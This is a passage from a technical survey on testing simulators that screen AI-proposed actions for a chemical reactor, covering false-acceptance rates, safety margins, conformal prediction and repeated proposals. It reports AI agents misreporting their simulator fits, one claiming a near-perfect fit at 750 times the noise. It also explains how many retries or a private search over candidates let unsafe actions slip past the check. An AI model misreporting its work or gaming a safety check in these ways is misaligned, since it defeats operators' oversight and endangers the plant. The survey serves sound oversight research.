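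Real test sets make this effect larger because they contain far more ordinary operation than cases that come close to a trip. An average over them therefore mostly measures how well the simulator predicts cases that any simulator would judge correctly.

### Trips and their timing

In an average, a missed trip also counts as an ordinary error of a few degrees. The nuclear industry has long tested directly for such events in the simulators it uses to train control-room operators. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed the criteria in 2003 and 2004, in answers to plant owners about the 1998 edition of the industry's standard. In identical circumstances, the simulator must trigger every alarm and automatic action that the plant would, and no others. Readings must also move in the right direction, and certain steady-state values must match to within 2%. The current edition, ANSI's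 *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), also includes simulator tests after real plant events.

For a trip that occurs in both the plant and the simulation, the timing error is

predicted trip time − real trip time

A positive value is the dangerous kind because the plant trips sooner than predicted. If a rollout shows a trip at 25 minutes and the plant trips at 12, a repair that takes 20 minutes comes too late. Engineers should count missed trips separately. Otherwise, a simulator's average timing error could fall just because it missed the trips that are hardest to predict. The recorded runs should also extend past the horizon. If the horizon is 30 minutes and the recording stops there, a trip predicted at 29 minutes that happens at 31 would count as a false alarm, even though the prediction was only two minutes off.

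A simulator that fails on RMSE can pass when it is scored on specific events, such as when a switch closes. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked AI agents to build simulators of five devices. One was a real switching magnet, whose moving part snaps shut when the current rises. A tiny error in the closing time produces a large momentary error, so only one of 35 simulators passed an RMSE threshold. Fourteen met set tolerances on nine features, which covered closing and release times, peak closing speeds and the steady current. The engineer who had built the magnet rated 28 of the simulators without seeing these scores, and those that missed more features tended to get lower ratings (rank correlation −0.80). But the feature test was too lenient as a pass mark, because it passed five of the seven simulators that the engineer rated "not good"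 overall.

### False acceptance and false rejection as rates

A decision test counts wrong verdicts of each kind against the cases in which that kind could occur:

false acceptance rate = unsafe actions accepted / all unsafe actions tested

false rejection rate = safe actions refused / all safe actions tested

In the eight-case example, the check with simulator A gets 25% of its verdicts wrong. This overall rate doesn't show that the check passes both unsafe actions, a false acceptance rate of 100%. It rejects none of the six safe actions, so its false rejection rate is 0%.

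The rates depend on both the simulator and the margin. With a 5 °C margin, the check accepts predicted peaks only up to 145 °C. It then accepts no unsafe actions with either simulator, but it refuses one safe action with simulator A and three with simulator B, so A becomes the better choice. A fair comparison therefore sets each simulator's margin to give the same false acceptance rate and then counts the safe actions refused with each.

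The proportion of accepted actions that are unsafe depends on how often the AI proposes unsafe actions, as well as on the check's false acceptance and false rejection rates. Suppose a check accepts 10% of unsafe proposals and rejects 20% of safe ones. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, it accepts 786, of which 2 (0.25%) are unsafe. If 200 are unsafe, it accepts 660, of which 20 (3%) are unsafe.

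### What a low false acceptance rate costs

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three robot safety filters at equal false acceptance rates. A robot's world model compresses camera images and motion readings into a list of numbers, called a latent. A latent safety filter uses those numbers to assess whether a planned action is safe, without running a long simulation.

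The test used a ball in a simulated U-shaped maze, with a randomly placed block visible only through the camera. An action was unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. One of the three filters used the latent of an ordinary world model. Another used a world model that the researchers had also trained to predict safety. The third had a separate image encoder, trained only on which actions were safe. The table shows the percentage of safe actions that each filter refused.

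| Target false acceptance rate | Ordinary world model | World model with safety training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

At the 2% level, the separate encoder roughly halved the refusals. Tightening the level from 2% to 0.2% roughly doubled the refusals for the two world-model filters. A developer who reports only the false acceptance rate can make any of these filters look safe by letting it refuse most of the robot's attempted actions.

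An overall false-acceptance rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of hazard. At the 2% setting, the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The world model had received images of the block but retained almost no information about it. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the separate encoder's filter did so in 86% of pairs. This is a reason for a plant to report false acceptances separately for each type of fault.

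The researchers also measured how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent. They grouped similar latents and actions into 900 cells and counted the safe actions that shared a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data. They made up 96 to 97% of safe actions for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on the size of the cells, and the trained filters refused far fewer safe actions because they could distinguish actions within a cell. But no filter can distinguish two situations if its inputs are identical for both. Similarly, a reactor simulator that doesn't model the condition of the cooling coil must give the same verdict for a clean coil and a dirty one.

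The refusals changed how often the ball collided and how often it reached the goal. With no filter, 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, and the ball reached the goal in 72% of the episodes where that was possible. The filter on the ordinary world model cut collisions to 4% but also cut goals reached to 39%. The filter on the separate encoder cut collisions to 7% and kept goals reached at 72%. These results come from one maze and one world model. The thresholds were set using random actions, so the rates may differ for actions that a planner chooses.

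### How many unsafe cases a test needs

Suppose a check has a false acceptance rate of p. It refuses one unsafe action with probability 1 − p, and N independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. After N unsafe test cases with no false acceptance, the confidence that the rate is below p is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Rate to be shown | Unsafe cases needed, with no false acceptance |
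|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rejecting all 20 unsafe cases in a test shows only that the simulator's false-acceptance rate is below about 14%. One false acceptance raises the number of cases needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 473. If engineers repair the simulator after a failure, they need new cases to test it, because the repair has fitted the simulator to the old ones.

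The cases must also be independent and resemble the actions the check will be used on. Starting the simulator at 299 different minutes of one upset is much closer to testing one case than 299. To account for this, Mootz and colleagues took only one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes when they set their thresholds.

Plant records seldom contain enough unsafe cases, because operators work hard to avoid them. A reactor that trips twice a year would take about 150 years to have 299 trips, and many of those would have nothing to do with a change like the one proposed. Owners would also replace equipment in that time, so the oldest records would describe a different plant. The records also can't show what would have happened if operators had taken the risky actions they decided against.

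In the foreword to its simulator standard, the American Nuclear Society (2019) notes that many nuclear plants now run steadily throughout the fuel cycle, which gives operators less experience of unusual events and makes training simulators more important. Steady operation also worsens the data shortage, because it leaves fewer events against which to test those simulators. Where plant data are missing, the NRC staff, in their answers, allow simulator results to be compared with engineers' best estimate of how the plant would respond.

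### Testing against a more detailed simulator

A detailed simulator can supply thousands of unsafe cases without endangering anyone. Engineers run the same actions in both it and the fast simulator and count the differences. This is a good way to find errors caused by long time steps, straight-line approximations or gaps in a learned surrogate's training.

It cannot reveal an error that both simulators share. For any one prediction,

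|fast − plant| ≤ |fast − detailed| + |detailed − plant|

If the fast simulator is always within 1 °C of the detailed one, and the detailed one is within 4 °C of the plant, the fast one can differ from the plant by up to 5 °C. Establishing the 4 °C limit requires plant data. Similarly, 299 unsafe cases without a false acceptance show only that the fast simulator rarely accepts an action that the detailed one classifies as unsafe.

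NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grades the evidence for a simulation's accuracy from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires a sound concept, and level 2 a good match with measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires a match with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and over much of its operating range. Level 4 requires a match in the real operating environment, for all outputs and over the whole range. A comparison with a more detailed simulator can count as evidence at levels 2 to 4, but only up to the level the detailed simulator has itself reached. The 2026 handbook adds that a fast surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the model it copies, plus some of its own.

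The standard also defines a domain of validation, the region that encloses all the conditions in which the simulation matched the data. A safety check could return no verdict on any proposal that would take the plant outside this region. The shape of the region matters. If engineers have tested high feed with a clean coil and low feed with a dirty one, a simple box drawn around those tests would also include high feed with a dirty coil, which nobody has tested.

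NASA's standard leaves the required accuracy to each project. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the data must overlap, which is easier to achieve when the simulation's range is wide. A plant owner following the standard would still have to set limits on false acceptances and trip timing.

The engineering society ASME publishes a family of standards on the same subject. The foundational one, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), was reaffirmed in 2025. According to an overview by ASME (2026), a newer standard, VVUQ 20.1, combines the differences between simulation and experiment across several variables and times, which suits a rollout. VVUQ 40, which covers medical devices, bases the required evidence on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. By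 that principle, a simulator whose result alone decides whether to increase the feed needs much stronger evidence than one that advises an operator.

### Simulators built by AI agents

Frochte and Schmidt point out that such guidelines assume a supplier who knows the physics and describes the model truthfully. They tested what happens when the supplier is an AI agent. Besides the magnet, the agents had to model four simulated systems: a mass on a spring with a damper, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train. For each, the agent received a short description, recorded experiments for fitting, one more for validation, and each sensor's noise level. It had to build the simulator from standard components in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, and fit the parameters itself.

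A simulator passed on accuracy if its RMSE for every output was at most √2 times the standard deviation of the sensor noise, σ, in both the fitting and the validation experiments. A systematic error b gives an expected mean squared error of σ² + b², so the threshold allows a systematic error as large as σ. The agents knew the noise level but not the threshold.

Seven of the sixteen language models never reached the accuracy threshold. The other nine produced 138 graded runs on the simulated systems. Of these, 80 passed, 47 followed the building rules but missed the accuracy threshold, and 11 broke the rules. Two of the nine models, Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol, passed every time on all four systems.

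In 41 of those 47 runs, the simulator already missed the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting. In two of the 41, the agent had mistakenly left the uncalibrated starting values in the file, and for one of these it reported a near-perfect fit when the file's actual error was 750 times the noise. In the other 39, the agent did fit the model, but the typical error was 3.6 times the noise. In 23 of these 39, the agent mentioned the excess error or a limitation of the model in its own report and delivered the simulator anyway. In only six of the 47 runs did the simulator fit its own data and then fail on the validation experiment. Most of the failures could therefore have been detected without new data, by comparing the fitting error with the stated noise.

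Stating the threshold in the instructions helped in a follow-up on three model-task combinations that had often failed, where 13 of 24 runs passed, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. Many agents had also replayed the recorded inputs incorrectly by drawing straight lines between the samples, which turned each sudden push into a gradual one and delayed it. On the spring and the sled, 17 of the 22 poor fits had this flaw and none of the 38 successful runs did. A plant replay can have the same flaw if its records contain only one feed reading a minute, because a sudden feed increase becomes a minute-long ramp.

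A simulator could pass the test and still be unreliable for actions stronger than those in the test. Nineteen simulators of the sled passed, but when the researchers tripled the pushes, the simulators' largest errors ranged from 1.01 to 1,035 times the noise. For a safety check, the test runs should therefore include actions at least as large as any the AI may propose.

A simulator can also match every measurement and still be wrong about quantities that nobody measured. One agent's model of the drive train stayed within 1.03 times the noise in every experiment it had been given and also passed five new ones. But over 20 simulated seconds, its motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. The agent had separately fitted two constants that physics requires to be equal. The model got the current and speed right, but its battery voltage was about half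 the true value. A check that used this simulator to enforce a voltage limit would be badly wrong despite the excellent test score. Comparing the motor's energy input with its output exposed the error in a single simulation, with no further measurements.

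## Safety margins and the guarantees they support

Suppose engineers replay recorded feed increases on the reactor and find that the simulator's errors in predicting the peak temperature follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 °C. The real peak then exceeds the predicted one by more than 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 °C in 5% of cases. With a 6.6 °C margin below the 150 °C trip, the check accepts predicted peaks up to 143.4 °C, so 142 °C passes and 145 °C fails.

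Errors often grow with the horizon. If the standard deviation doubles to 8 °C over a longer rollout, the margin doubles to 13.2 °C. The check then accepts predicted peaks only up to 136.8 °C, so a predicted peak of 142 °C fails too. A prediction that the reactor will stay at 140 °C would also fail if it had the same uncertainty.

This margin depends on assumptions that may not hold. If a dirty coil makes the predictions 3 °C too low on average, the margin has to be 9.6 °C, and 142 °C fails. If large errors are more common than in a bell curve, more than 5% of real peaks will exceed the allowance. The 4 °C figure comes from past runs, so it applies only to similar actions on a reactor in similar condition. Other methods replace the bell curve with a fixed bound on the error or a direct count of past errors.

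### Limits that tighten at each step

A worst-case method assumes that no one-step error exceeds some bound ε. The error-growth formula then gives the largest possible error after each step, and the check subtracts that error from the limit. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*. The table shows the tightened temperature limit for one-minute steps and an ε of 0.1 °C. L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error.

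| L per minute | After 1 min | After 10 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 149.9 °C | 149.3 °C | 149.0 °C |
| 1 | 149.9 °C | 149.0 °C | 147.0 °C |
| 1.1 | 149.9 °C | 148.4 °C | 133.6 °C |

If the rollout stays below the tightened limit at every step, the real temperature stays below 150 °C throughout. This guarantee is deterministic and covers every action, provided that ε and L are correct. However, the tightened limit becomes very restrictive in a runaway system. At L = 1.1, the limit after 30 minutes is below the reactor's normal 140 °C, so the check would reject even an action that keeps the reactor at its normal temperature.

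Feedback can make the tightening less severe. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that a controller can correct part of any deviation from the plan. They scale each limit to 1 and reduce it at step i by

c(1 + r + r² + … + r^(i−1))

Here c is the allowance for the first step, and r is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of correction. In their pendulum experiment, c was 0.02 and r was about 0.995, so the allowance grew from 2% of the limit at the first step to about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. With the same values, it would pass 100% at step 58, so no plan that long could satisfy the limits.

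### How a predictive safety filter uses these limits

The predictive safety filter applies tightened limits to a backup plan. For each proposed input, it works as follows:

1. It searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed input. The plan must stay within the tightened limits and avoid regions where the model is too uncertain. It must also end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.
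2. If a plan can start with the proposed input itself, the filter sends that input unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest safe alternative.
3. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it looks for one that is a step shorter. The rest of the previous plan, slightly corrected, should still work if the model error has stayed within its bound.
4. It keeps shortening the plan at later steps if necessary, until the system reaches the safe set and the known controller takes over.

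The pendulum had to swing from hanging straight down, at 0°, to upright, at 180°, without passing 185°. The terminal safe set consisted of low-speed states within 30° of straight down, where the filter could switch off the motor. On the way up, every input therefore had to leave the pendulum able to return to this set within 20 steps. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without having broken a limit. The same learning controller broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

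Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any chosen tightening of the limits, the filter can handle a small enough model error. If the error stays that small at all times with probability p, and the filter finds a plan at the start, the system stays within its limits at all times with probability at least p. The proof also assumes a valid terminal safe set and a system in which control can correct small deviations.

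This guarantee is strong because it covers all future operation of the system. But the theorem doesn't include a figure for how small the error must be. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding one by simulation, reducing the permitted error until every sampled run stays within the limits. A plant owner would then have to show that the real error stays below that figure at all future times, which can't be proved from any finite set of records.

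An error larger than the bound can leave the filter with no plan that stays within the limits. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small departures from the assumptions can cause this when the system most needs a safe input. Their method lets a plan break the limits when necessary. It first calculates the smallest violation that any plan can achieve, then finds the input closest to the proposed one that keeps the violation to that minimum.

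This simple version always produces an input, but it may not bring the system back within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits further along the plan and add a penalty for ending outside the safe set. They prove that the violation then shrinks from step to step, although the proof assumes an exact model. This kind of recovery suits a limit that the system can exceed briefly, but it is less useful for the reactor's 150 °C limit, because exceeding that limit shuts the reactor down.

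### Why the rollout needs a safe ending

A robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A one-second rollout at constant speed ends 1 metre from the wall without a collision. The rollout is accurate at every step, but by the time it ends the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) prevents this by requiring every plan to end with the robot stopped. The filter simulates the proposed input for one step and then tries many random continuations that bring the robot to a standstill. If at least one continuation avoids every obstacle, the filter accepts the input and stores that continuation as a backup. A stopped robot can stay stopped, so the backup never runs out. The method requires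 a horizon longer than the robot's stopping time under maximum braking.

Park and colleagues also limit false rejections. When the filter refuses an input, another random continuation is unlikely to have been safe. Both results assume an exact model, so a real robot would also need a safety margin.

A chemical plant has no simple equivalent of standing still, so a safe ending for the reactor might require a steady or falling temperature, little unreacted feed, a cooling valve with spare capacity, and no tank level drifting towards its limit. The vent fault in *OperAItor* took far longer than the 30-minute rollout to trip the untended plant, but a test for drifting pressures and levels might have given early warning of it.

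The horizon has to be long enough to reach a safe ending, but every extra step adds to the allowance for error. Engineers can shorten the horizon by simulating a retreat. Suppose the check runs every 5 minutes, and cutting the feed and applying full cooling brings the reactor to a safe ending within 12 minutes. The rollout then needs to cover only 17 minutes, with 5 for the feed increase and 12 for the retreat. At L = 1.1, the tightened limit is 145.9 °C after 17 minutes, compared with 133.6 °C after 30.

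With this approach, approval depends on the retreat working when the controller triggers it, rather than on predicting the full 20-minute effect of the feed increase. The feed valve must close, and the cooling must perform as well as it does in the simulation. The safe ending must also suit the reactor's present condition, because a dirty cooling coil may prevent the controller from holding a state that it could hold with a clean one.

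### A bound that depends on the state and the action

A single error bound has to cover the worst combination of state and action, so it is larger than necessary for the others. A *simulation-gap function* gives a separate bound for each combination. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) calculated one for a small wheeled robot by comparing a three-equation model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise.

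The researchers ran the detailed simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and command, averaged the results and compared the average with the simple model's prediction. They then fitted the lowest function that lay above all the observed differences, and added allowances for states between the samples and for the limited number of runs.

The robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point when its controller used an earlier gap function that ignored randomness, and in none of 1,000 runs when it used the new function. By the zero-failure rule, the collision rate with the new function from that starting point is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. However, the robot's speed changed the fitted bound on its position by less than 1%, so a constant bound would have worked almost as well here.

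The formal guarantee is weaker than the test result. It gives a probability of 95.95% that the robot's average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, but it doesn't cover individual runs. For the reactor, a guarantee of this kind could hold with an average peak of 149 °C, but many runs would still cause a trip if individual peaks varied by several degrees.

The comparison was also between two pieces of software, so the bound leaves out any error they share. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator closely matches reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

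### Measuring the gap on real robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, had earlier measured such a gap on hardware. They used the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. For both, the simulator was a "unicycle" model that tracks only position and heading. Their procedure had five steps:

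1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command and measure how far the result differs from the model's prediction one step later.
2. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference.
3. Add a random disturbance of up to that size to every step of the simulator.
4. Test the controller in random simulated scenarios, and revise it until the tests show at least 99% success with 95% confidence.
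5. Run the controller on the real robot without further tuning.

By the zero-failure rule, with 95% confidence in each case, the 600 measurements on the Robotarium gave a bound that holds for at least 99.5% of differences, and the 100 measurements on the four-legged robot gave one that holds for at least 97%.

All 40 hardware runs on the Robotarium succeeded, as did all 10 on the four-legged robot. These results are encouraging, and few of the other methods have been shown to work this well on physical machines. But 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and 10 only that it is below about 26%. The runs are consistent with the 99% success rate found in simulation but are too few to confirm it.

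The guarantee covers a single step. If up to 0.5% of steps can fall outside the bound, a run of 200 steps may well include one. The simulator's use of random disturbances is a bigger concern, because they partly cancel and so can understate the effect of a steady bias, such as that from a dirty coil. Engineers who copy this procedure should therefore also test a steady disturbance in the most dangerous direction.

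The bound also applies only to states and commands chosen in the same random way. Akella and colleagues could send random commands because little could go wrong in their laboratory. A plant operator can't do that with a reactor, and an AI's proposals would not be random in any case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a margin without assuming a bell curve. In the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, engineers set aside some runs that they did not use to build or tune the simulator. Following the account by Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, the calculation for the reactor would be:

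1. Fix the simulator and choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5%.
2. Replay n calibration runs and give each one a score, here the real peak minus the predicted peak.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The k-th score is the margin. If k is larger than n, there are too few runs to give a margin.
5. Accept a new proposal only if its predicted peak plus the margin is below the limit.

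With 19 runs and a 5% miss rate, k is 19, so the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. Suppose that error is 7 °C. A predicted peak of 142 °C passes, because 142 + 7 = 149. A predicted peak of 145 °C fails, because 145 + 7 = 152.

This works if the new proposal's error and the other 19 are equally likely to fall in any order, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*. The new error then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the margin covers it with a probability of at least 95%. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so the method gives no margin. With 99 runs, k is 95, so the four largest errors don't affect the margin.

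This guarantee holds even with a poor simulator, but the margin is then large and causes more false rejections. The calibration runs must resemble the new proposal, but they don't have to include any trips. This makes them much easier to collect than the unsafe cases needed to measure a false acceptance rate. If the simulator is accurate in ordinary operation but predicts temperatures 3 °C too low near the trip, a margin based on ordinary runs will be too small there.

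### Covering every step of a rollout

A single score is enough for checking a peak temperature, but some checks need a bound on the error at every step, for example because the limit changes over time or a robot passes several obstacles. A separate 95% bound for each of 30 steps would not give 95% coverage for the whole rollout, since each step adds another chance of a miss.

One solution is to split the risk evenly across the steps. For a total risk of 5% over 30 steps, each step gets 5%/30, or 1 in 600. The rule for k then requires at least 599 calibration errors for each bound. Alternatively, engineers can score each run by its largest error at any step. A margin on that score covers the whole rollout, so 19 runs are enough. The table gives the minimum numbers for 30 steps.

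| Total risk | Calibration errors per bound if the risk is split | Runs if each is scored by its largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 299 | 9 |
| 5% | 599 | 19 |
| 1% | 2,999 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 29,999 | 999 |

Scoring by the largest error applies the same margin at every step, so the margin is usually too wide early in the rollout, when errors are still small. One refinement weights each step's error separately before taking the largest. The choice between this refinement and splitting the risk matters most when data are scarce. With 1,000 calibration runs, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same results for both methods in most tasks, though splitting the risk did better in one drone task.

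Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues instead calibrate a margin for the one-step error only, then substitute it for ε in the error-growth formula to get the margin for every later step.

For 30 steps at a total risk of 5%, this needs 599 one-step errors in total, instead of 599 for each step. But the errors can't come from 599 consecutive minutes of one run, because each minute depends on the one before. The researchers instead drew independent samples from the states that their simulated test system visits in the long run. Over five steps, the resulting margin kept misses below the guaranteed rate and was smaller than a margin based on the largest error, while an unadjusted one-step margin soon missed too often.

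That test system had no control actions. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues point out that changing the control policy can change which states a system visits and so invalidate the calibration. This is a serious problem for checking actions before execution. A feed increase, for example, is meant to move the reactor away from its usual states, so margins calibrated on steady operation don't cover it.

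### Planning with conformal margins in 2026

Several research groups have tested conformal margins on simulated robots. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) used a neural network to predict the motion of a drone subject to random disturbances. They calibrated the margin on 100 random planning problems, each with five obstacles and a goal. For each problem, they executed ten plans and recorded the largest deviation from the predicted path. The planner then enlarged every obstacle and shrank the goal by the margin.

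With a target of 90%, every plan the planner returned reached the goal without a collision. On the same problems, the same planner without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. Even a target of 30% raised success to about 80%. The drawback was that the planner found no plan for some problems, more often as the target rose. The success rates exclude those problems.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) planned robot movements from camera images with a learned world model. Their margin varies with the state and the action, so it can be wider where the model is less reliable. They split the risk across the steps and calculated how far each error could spread under feedback. They also calibrated the classifier that judges whether a predicted state is safe, and kept plans within the region covered by their data.

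The researchers tested three tasks with 35 random combinations of start and goal. When the robot had to move a cube without lifting it above 9 cm, 94% of runs with margins stayed within the limit, compared with 25 to 31% without margins, depending on the version. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the share of safe runs rose from 69–78% to 100% with margins, while the share that reached the goal fell from 92% to 89%. In a simpler arm movement, every run was safe with or without margins. The margins added less than a tenth of a second to each planning step.

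These gains are large, but the guarantee requires errors during planned movements to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues tried to ensure this by collecting calibration data from varied random runs. They also ran the rope task on real arms, but only with the planner without margins.

Ma and colleagues trained control policies to be easier to certify. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a useful safety guarantee for at least 50 steps, while policies from other methods had none beyond about 20. In the drone tasks, two other methods achieved equally strong guarantees, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay almost still. A high certified probability of safety, like a low false acceptance rate, can therefore result from a system doing very little.

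The certified probabilities are also lower than "provably safe" might suggest. The calculation takes the share of 2,000 test starts that pass, subtracts about 3 percentage points, then multiplies by 0.9 for the conformal bound and by 0.95 for the statistical confidence. Even if every test start passes, the certified probability of safety is only about 83%. The theorem also assumes that the conformal bound has 90% coverage for every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states.

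### What a 95% guarantee covers

That average matters for plant actions too. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are small setpoint changes and 50 are large feed increases. If the margin covers the error for every small change but for none of the large increases, it covers 95% of proposals, so the guarantee holds even though the margin fails for the most dangerous type of action. Natraj and colleagues say that their probability is "not a per-task guarantee".

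The 95% is also a rate across all proposals, not just those the check accepts. If the check accepts 200 of the 1,000 and all 50 misses are among them, a quarter of the accepted actions have errors larger than the margin. Some of these would still peak below the limit and cause no trip, but the risk of a trip per accepted action could be far above 5%.

Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating each type of action separately. At a 5% miss rate, large feed increases would need at least 19 calibration runs of their own. Another option is to divide each error by the size of the feed change, so that larger changes get larger margins. Both methods make the average more relevant to a given proposal, but neither turns it into a guarantee for that proposal.

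A small calibration set adds another uncertainty, because the guarantee is also an average over the sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, about one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 85% of new errors. To have 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of new errors, engineers can use the largest error from 59 runs. Akella and colleagues used the same calculation for their robots.

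However many calibration runs there are, they don't help if the plant has since changed. Suppose the cooling coil was clean during all the runs, and the largest error was 3 °C. Once the coil is dirty, the check still adds only 3 °C to the predicted 142 °C and accepts a feed increase that takes the real reactor to 151 °C. A worst-case bound from the same runs would fail in the same way. New catalyst, a retuned controller or a different feedstock can have a similar effect, and so can an AI whose proposals shift towards actions that are rare in the records.

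Some methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, widen the margin after misses occur, but by then the plant has already carried out the actions that led to them. After a known change, it is safer to discard the old runs and start again. For a 5% miss rate, the check then has no valid conformal margin until the plant has completed at least 19 comparable runs, so operators need another way to approve those runs.

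## What repeated proposals do to the error rate

The margin calculations so far are for a single proposal. An AI can usually try again after a proposal fails, and each attempt is another chance for a simulator error to let an unsafe action through.

Take the reactor whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4 °C. With a 6.6 °C margin, the check accepts predicted peaks up to 143.4 °C. Suppose a feed increase would really take the reactor to exactly 150 °C, the trip temperature. It passes only if the simulator predicts a peak at least 6.6 °C too low, which happens 5% of the time. If the AI makes four such proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

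1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

With ten proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 40.1%. The simulator is as accurate as before, but the AI stops at the first proposal that passes, so the plant receives the one whose peak temperature the simulator underestimated. More dangerous actions pass less often. A single action with a true peak of 152 °C passes 1.6% of the time, but at least one of ten such actions passes about 15% of the time.

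Many retries are harmless. If the AI responds to a refusal by halving the feed increase, the real peak falls along with the predicted one. A retry is dangerous when it lowers only the predicted peak, and the rollout alone doesn't show whether the real peak has fallen too.

Attempts are also easy to undercount. *OperAItor* allows four proposals per decision, but a model that decides every 5 minutes can make 48 proposals in an hour. An AI that tries 500 actions on its own copy of the simulator and submits the best one has made 500 attempts, but the check records only one.

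### When proposals share the same errors

Simulation errors for similar proposals are rarely independent. Rollouts of a 5% and a 5.2% feed increase start from the same estimated state and assume the same clean cooling coil, so their errors will be nearly equal. The table shows the chance that at least one proposal passes when every true peak is 150 °C.

| Proposals | Identical errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent errors | Highest possible |
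|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 14% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 40.1% | 50% |

Shared simulator errors lower the chance that at least one proposal passes, because near-copies of a rejected proposal tend to fail too. The last column applies if no two proposals pass on the same occasion. An AI could move towards that case by trying very different actions, so that an error that makes one less likely to pass makes another more likely to.

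These figures are averages over many occasions, and errors shared across predictions concentrate the risk in some of those occasions. Suppose a dirty coil makes every prediction 3 °C too low, on top of independent errors of the usual size. A single proposal with a true peak of 150 °C then passes 19% of the time, and at least one of ten such proposals passes 87% of the time. Because the coil stays dirty between decisions, the check may approve the same kind of unsafe action for weeks.

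### The optimizer's curse

Some systems simulate several candidates and choose the one with the best predicted result. If ten candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the winner looks on average 1.54σ better than it is, or 6.2 °C in the reactor. If all ten actions would actually peak at 150 °C, the winner's predicted peak averages 143.8 °C, just above the highest predicted peak that passes the check. The average overestimate is 0.85σ for three candidates and about 2.04σ for thirty. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate for ten candidates falls to 1.09σ.

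Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulation results and confirmed that this overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is then usually chosen for its true value rather than because of estimation error.

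Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about such options. Suppose comparable feed increases usually peak around 148 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A predicted peak of 142 °C then gets a weight of 3² / (3² + 4²) = 36%, and the corrected estimate is 148 − 0.36 × 6 = 145.8 °C. This works for any number of candidates, but only if the 148 °C figure describes the actions that the AI now proposes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to estimate how good the chosen one is, and a safety check needs the estimate.

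### Model exploitation

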